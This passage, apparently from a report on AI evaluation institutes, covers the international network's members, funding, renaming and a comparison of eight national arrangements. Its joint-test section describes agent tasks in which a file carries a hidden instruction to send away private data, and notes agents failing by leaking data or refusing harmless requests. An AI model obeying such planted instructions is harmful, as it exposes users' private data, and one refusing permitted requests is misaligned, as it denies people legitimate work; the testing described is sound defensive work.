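Many of these bodies also work together through a network of institutes that Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its members first met in San Francisco that November. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. India is not a member, although the network held discussions at India's AI summit in February 2026.

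The United States was the network's first chair. At the first meeting the members agreed to cooperate on research, testing methods, the interpretation of results, and the inclusion of more countries, according to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*. Governments and foundations also promised more than $11 million, mainly for research on the risks of AI-made content, such as fraud and sexual images of people who did not consent.

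| Funder | Promise |
|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | $3.8 million in one fiscal year, partly for other AI work abroad |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
| Australia, through its science agency | $1.42 million a year |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and philanthropists | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 |

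These sums total $11.27 million, counting one year of funding each from South Korea and Australia. Governments promised about 62% of that and private funders the rest. It is unclear how much of the American $3.8 million was spent, because the Trump administration closed USAID in 2025.

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name leaves out "safety", a word the US center had dropped from its own name six months earlier. Britain became the network's coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

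The US center hosted that meeting and remained a member. NIST's account two months later, *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), does not mention Britain's new role. It says the center takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". These aims are more political than the network's work, which is mostly about technical questions such as how to set up an automated test.

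The US still has considerable influence on that work. In 2026 the network finished its first guide to good practice, written for independent evaluators. The guide covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, get the best performance from a model, and keep proper records. It builds on the US center's draft guidance on automated tests, so a small university group could follow methods that began at NIST without ever dealing with the US center.

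### A joint test of AI agents

The network's third and largest joint test, published in July 2025, examined AI agents in nine languages. Nine members took part, and one could hardly have done the work alone. The United States was not among the listed participants. In the first joint test, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results.

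Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of private information. The testers began with 158 tasks in English, most of them from public collections. Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud. Members then translated the tasks and the agents' tools into eight languages, including Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu, and native speakers checked the translations. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe three kinds of task:

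- The user asks for something harmful, such as another person's chat history. The agent should refuse.
- The user asks for something harmless, but a file that the agent reads contains a hidden instruction to send away private data. The agent should ignore the instruction.
- The user asks for something harmless that is easy to do unsafely, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contains a password. The agent should leave that tweet out or ask what to do.

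The tools were simulated, so no agent could really send money or publish a password. One large closed model and one smaller open model acted as agents. Two other models judged the agents' behavior, and speakers of each language checked the judgments.

The agents passed only about 40% of the tasks in English, slightly more than in the other languages overall. The larger model's best pass rate in any language was about 57%, and the smaller model's was about 35%. In an earlier joint test of ordinary conversations, the best rates were about 99%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

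The agents did not necessarily do harm in most of the tasks they failed, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, in the third kind of task, could not use its tools properly. The testers also deliberately gave the agents few protections, and the earlier test used different models and subjects. But the drop is large enough that it would be unwise to assume a model that refuses harmful requests in conversation will behave equally well as an agent.

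The judges were not reliable either. One disagreed with the human reviewers on about 23% of the tasks and the other on about 28%, and both were too lenient in most languages. The test suggests that evaluators still needed people who know the language in 2025, even though they are expensive.

UK AISI led the other part, on hacking. Testers from Britain, Australia and the European Commission ran two open models on public hacking challenges, giving each model ten attempts at every task. They then changed one setting at a time to see which ones affected the results. The Commission describes its role in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

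Doubling the amount of text a model could process in each attempt led to almost no extra successes. Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, mattered for one model but not the other. The testers also found faults in the virtual computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks the models failed. The models could still have solved these tasks another way, but the faults may have lowered their scores. An institute that had not read the records of the attempts might have attributed some of its own mistakes to the models.

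The members did not name the models from the third test, so a business can't use the results to choose a product. The test was more useful to the institutes. Kenya and Canada could take part in work that would have strained their staff if they had done it alone, and Singapore got expert help with languages that its own researchers could not have judged.

### Comparing the arrangements

Published comparisons of the institutes are of limited help in deciding which arrangement works best. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) concluded that the Seoul summit had laid the groundwork for cooperation through national institutes, and that India seemed to have the political appetite for one. India did announce one five months later. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) presented the network as a way to advance the science of AI safety. Neither could compare results, because both appeared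 before the South Korean and Indian institutes opened and long before the EU could demand access to a model.

The table compares the eight arrangements in early December 2026.

| Body | How it recruits outsiders | Who pays for their work | Source of access to closed models | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US center | Individual agreements, and NIST's consortium by application | Mostly the partners themselves or other federal agencies, with some contracts from the center | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Guidance, and since June 2026 assessments of Chinese models only |
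| UK AISI | Mostly open grant competitions | UK AISI, with companies, foundations and other governments | Voluntary agreements with at least four developers | Assessments of American and Chinese models, research and free software |
| EU AI Office | Competitive contracts and a panel of 60 scientists | The EU | Legal power since August 2, 2026 | Rules, guidance and the code of practice, but no known compulsory evaluation |
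| Canada | CIFAR's calls for proposals | The federal government, through CIFAR | Voluntary | Lists of grants, an annual review and papers on methods |
| Singapore | Government appointment of one university, which works with others | The government | Voluntary | Papers on methods and joint test results |
| South Korea | A consortium of 24 founding members | The government for the institute, with members contributing their own skills | Voluntary | Joint test results, with a risk map in development |
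| Japan | Links among ministries and public institutes, and working groups for companies | Mostly the public bodies that take part | Voluntary | Plans, evaluation guides and annual reports |
| India | Calls for projects and for institutions to host cells | The IndiaAI Mission for projects | Voluntary | Lists of selected projects |
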